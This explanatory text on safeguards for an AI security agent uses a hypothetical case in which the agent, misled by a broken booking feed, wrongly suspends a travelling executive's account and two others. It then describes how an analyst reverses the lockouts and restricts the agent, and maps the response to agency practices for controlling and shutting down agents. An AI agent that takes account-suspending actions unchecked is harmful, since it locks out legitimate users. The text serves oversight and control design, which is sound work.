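A confidence threshold offers little protection when an agent is confidently wrong. An approver who sees only the agent's summary may repeat its mistake. Other safeguards do not depend on the agent's verdict, if software outside the model enforces them. *PocketAgents* (2026) describes one way to enforce them, a checkpoint between an agent's output and the live system. A recommendation such as "block the suspicious host" must name a specific action, target and scope before it can change anything.

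| Safeguard | What it limits | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Excluded targets | Harm to the most critical systems | Someone forgets to update the list |
| Hourly cap | The number of people or machines one error affects | The first few mistakes, and delays in a large attack |
| Automatic expiry | How long a forgotten containment lasts | A real intruder may regain access |
| Milder action first | The harm to each user | An intruder who knows the password signs in again |
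| Narrow permissions | The most destructive actions | Misuse of the actions that remain |
| Tested reversal | How long each mistake lasts | Nobody notices that there is anything to reverse |

Automatic expiry works better for blocked IP addresses than for suspended accounts. If a block expires too early, the firewall can restore it at the next alert, but if an account reopens automatically while an intruder still has the password, the intruder can get back in. Setting a deadline for an analyst to review a suspended account is safer than reopening it automatically.

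### An executive locked out while travelling

Suppose a company's new chief financial officer flies from London to Singapore. At 02:10 London time, her phone signs in from her hotel while her office computer is still fetching email in London, and the two locations set off an alert. The agent checks her travel bookings, finds none because the feed from the booking system broke two days earlier, and concludes that she is not travelling. It classifies the alert as a true positive with a confidence score of 93, and at 02:14 a playbook ends her sessions and suspends her account. The company requires approval before suspending executives' accounts, but nobody has added her to the list of executives.

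At 02:31 she calls the SOC's emergency number. An intruder could make the same call, so the analyst calls her back on the number in her personnel file and confirms the trip with the travel agency's night desk. The sign-in log supports her story, because the only device still attempting to sign in to the account is the phone she registered months ago.

Before reversing the suspension, the analyst looks for changes an intruder might have made, such as a new forwarding rule or a newly registered phone, and finds none. He re-enables the account at 02:52, 38 minutes after she was locked out, and stays on the line until she can open her email. He also checks whether the agent contained her laptop.

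The analyst then compares the agent's trace with the playbook's log and the identity service's record, and finds the booking system's empty answer in the trace. He searches other cases for the same empty answer and finds nine more verdicts since the feed broke. Two of them led to suspensions, and one of the suspended employees is on leave and hasn't noticed. The analyst reviews both accounts and restores them.

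#### Stopping the agent

One wrongful suspension would not necessarily justify stopping the agent, since its threshold allows for some mistakes, but several with the same cause do, because the next traveller could be locked out too. At 03:20 the analyst restores the approval gate for suspensions and switches off the playbook's automatic branch, so the agent can keep investigating but can no longer suspend anyone by itself. Stopping it mid-task, as CrowdStrike allows, might have left the earlier suspensions in place.

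The October 2026 practices from NIST, NSA and CISA are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, but the agencies say they may also apply to organisations that deploy them. NSA encourages every organisation using such systems to adopt them. The ten practices fall into five stages, and most have a counterpart in this case:

- **Prepare:** (1) technical controls and (2) staff readiness. The agencies recommend a way to block or terminate an agent quickly, and drills in using it. The analyst should have practised restoring the gate.
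- **Detect:** (3) monitoring for unexpected activity and (4) checking the monitors themselves. An alert about the broken booking feed would have exposed the fault two days earlier.
- **Respond:** (5) collecting and analysing evidence and (6) shutting down unwanted activity. The SOC keeps the traces and removes the agent's power to suspend accounts.
- **Recover:** (7) verifying and strengthening containment before the agent resumes. "Containment" here means the limits on the agent, not the isolation of an attacker.
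- **Report:** (8) coordinating with those affected, (9) notifying the government and (10) sharing information publicly. The SOC tells all three employees what happened. Notifying the government is probably unnecessary for three brief lockouts, but an anonymised account would help other SOCs.

*Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (Hale, 2026) puts evidence collection before shutdown. But while an agent is still locking people out, a SOC should remove the agent's authority first. Restoring an approval gate does this without erasing the evidence.

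Johnson (2026) reports in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that the agencies also want AI companies to have shutdown policies and to involve executives in decisions to pause or restart a project. A SOC cannot wait for an executive before pausing an agent, so the company can authorise the on-call analyst to pause it at any time and require a manager's decision to restart it.

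#### Changing the rule

When travel data is missing or out of date, the agent may now end the user's sessions, but an analyst must decide whether to suspend the account. The team chose this over exempting all executives from suspension, which would have been the quickest fix, because intruders particularly want those accounts. The list of executives now comes directly from the personnel system. Johnson notes that the agencies caution against relying only on AI to monitor AI, so the team uses ordinary software to raise an alert when the booking feed stops.

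The team replays the ten affected cases under the new rule, together with past cases of real account theft. The rule must leave the travellers' accounts active and still catch the thefts. The agent then returns to shadow running, and a manager decides when it may suspend accounts again. The team also includes the 38 minutes in its estimate of the harm caused by a wrongful suspension.
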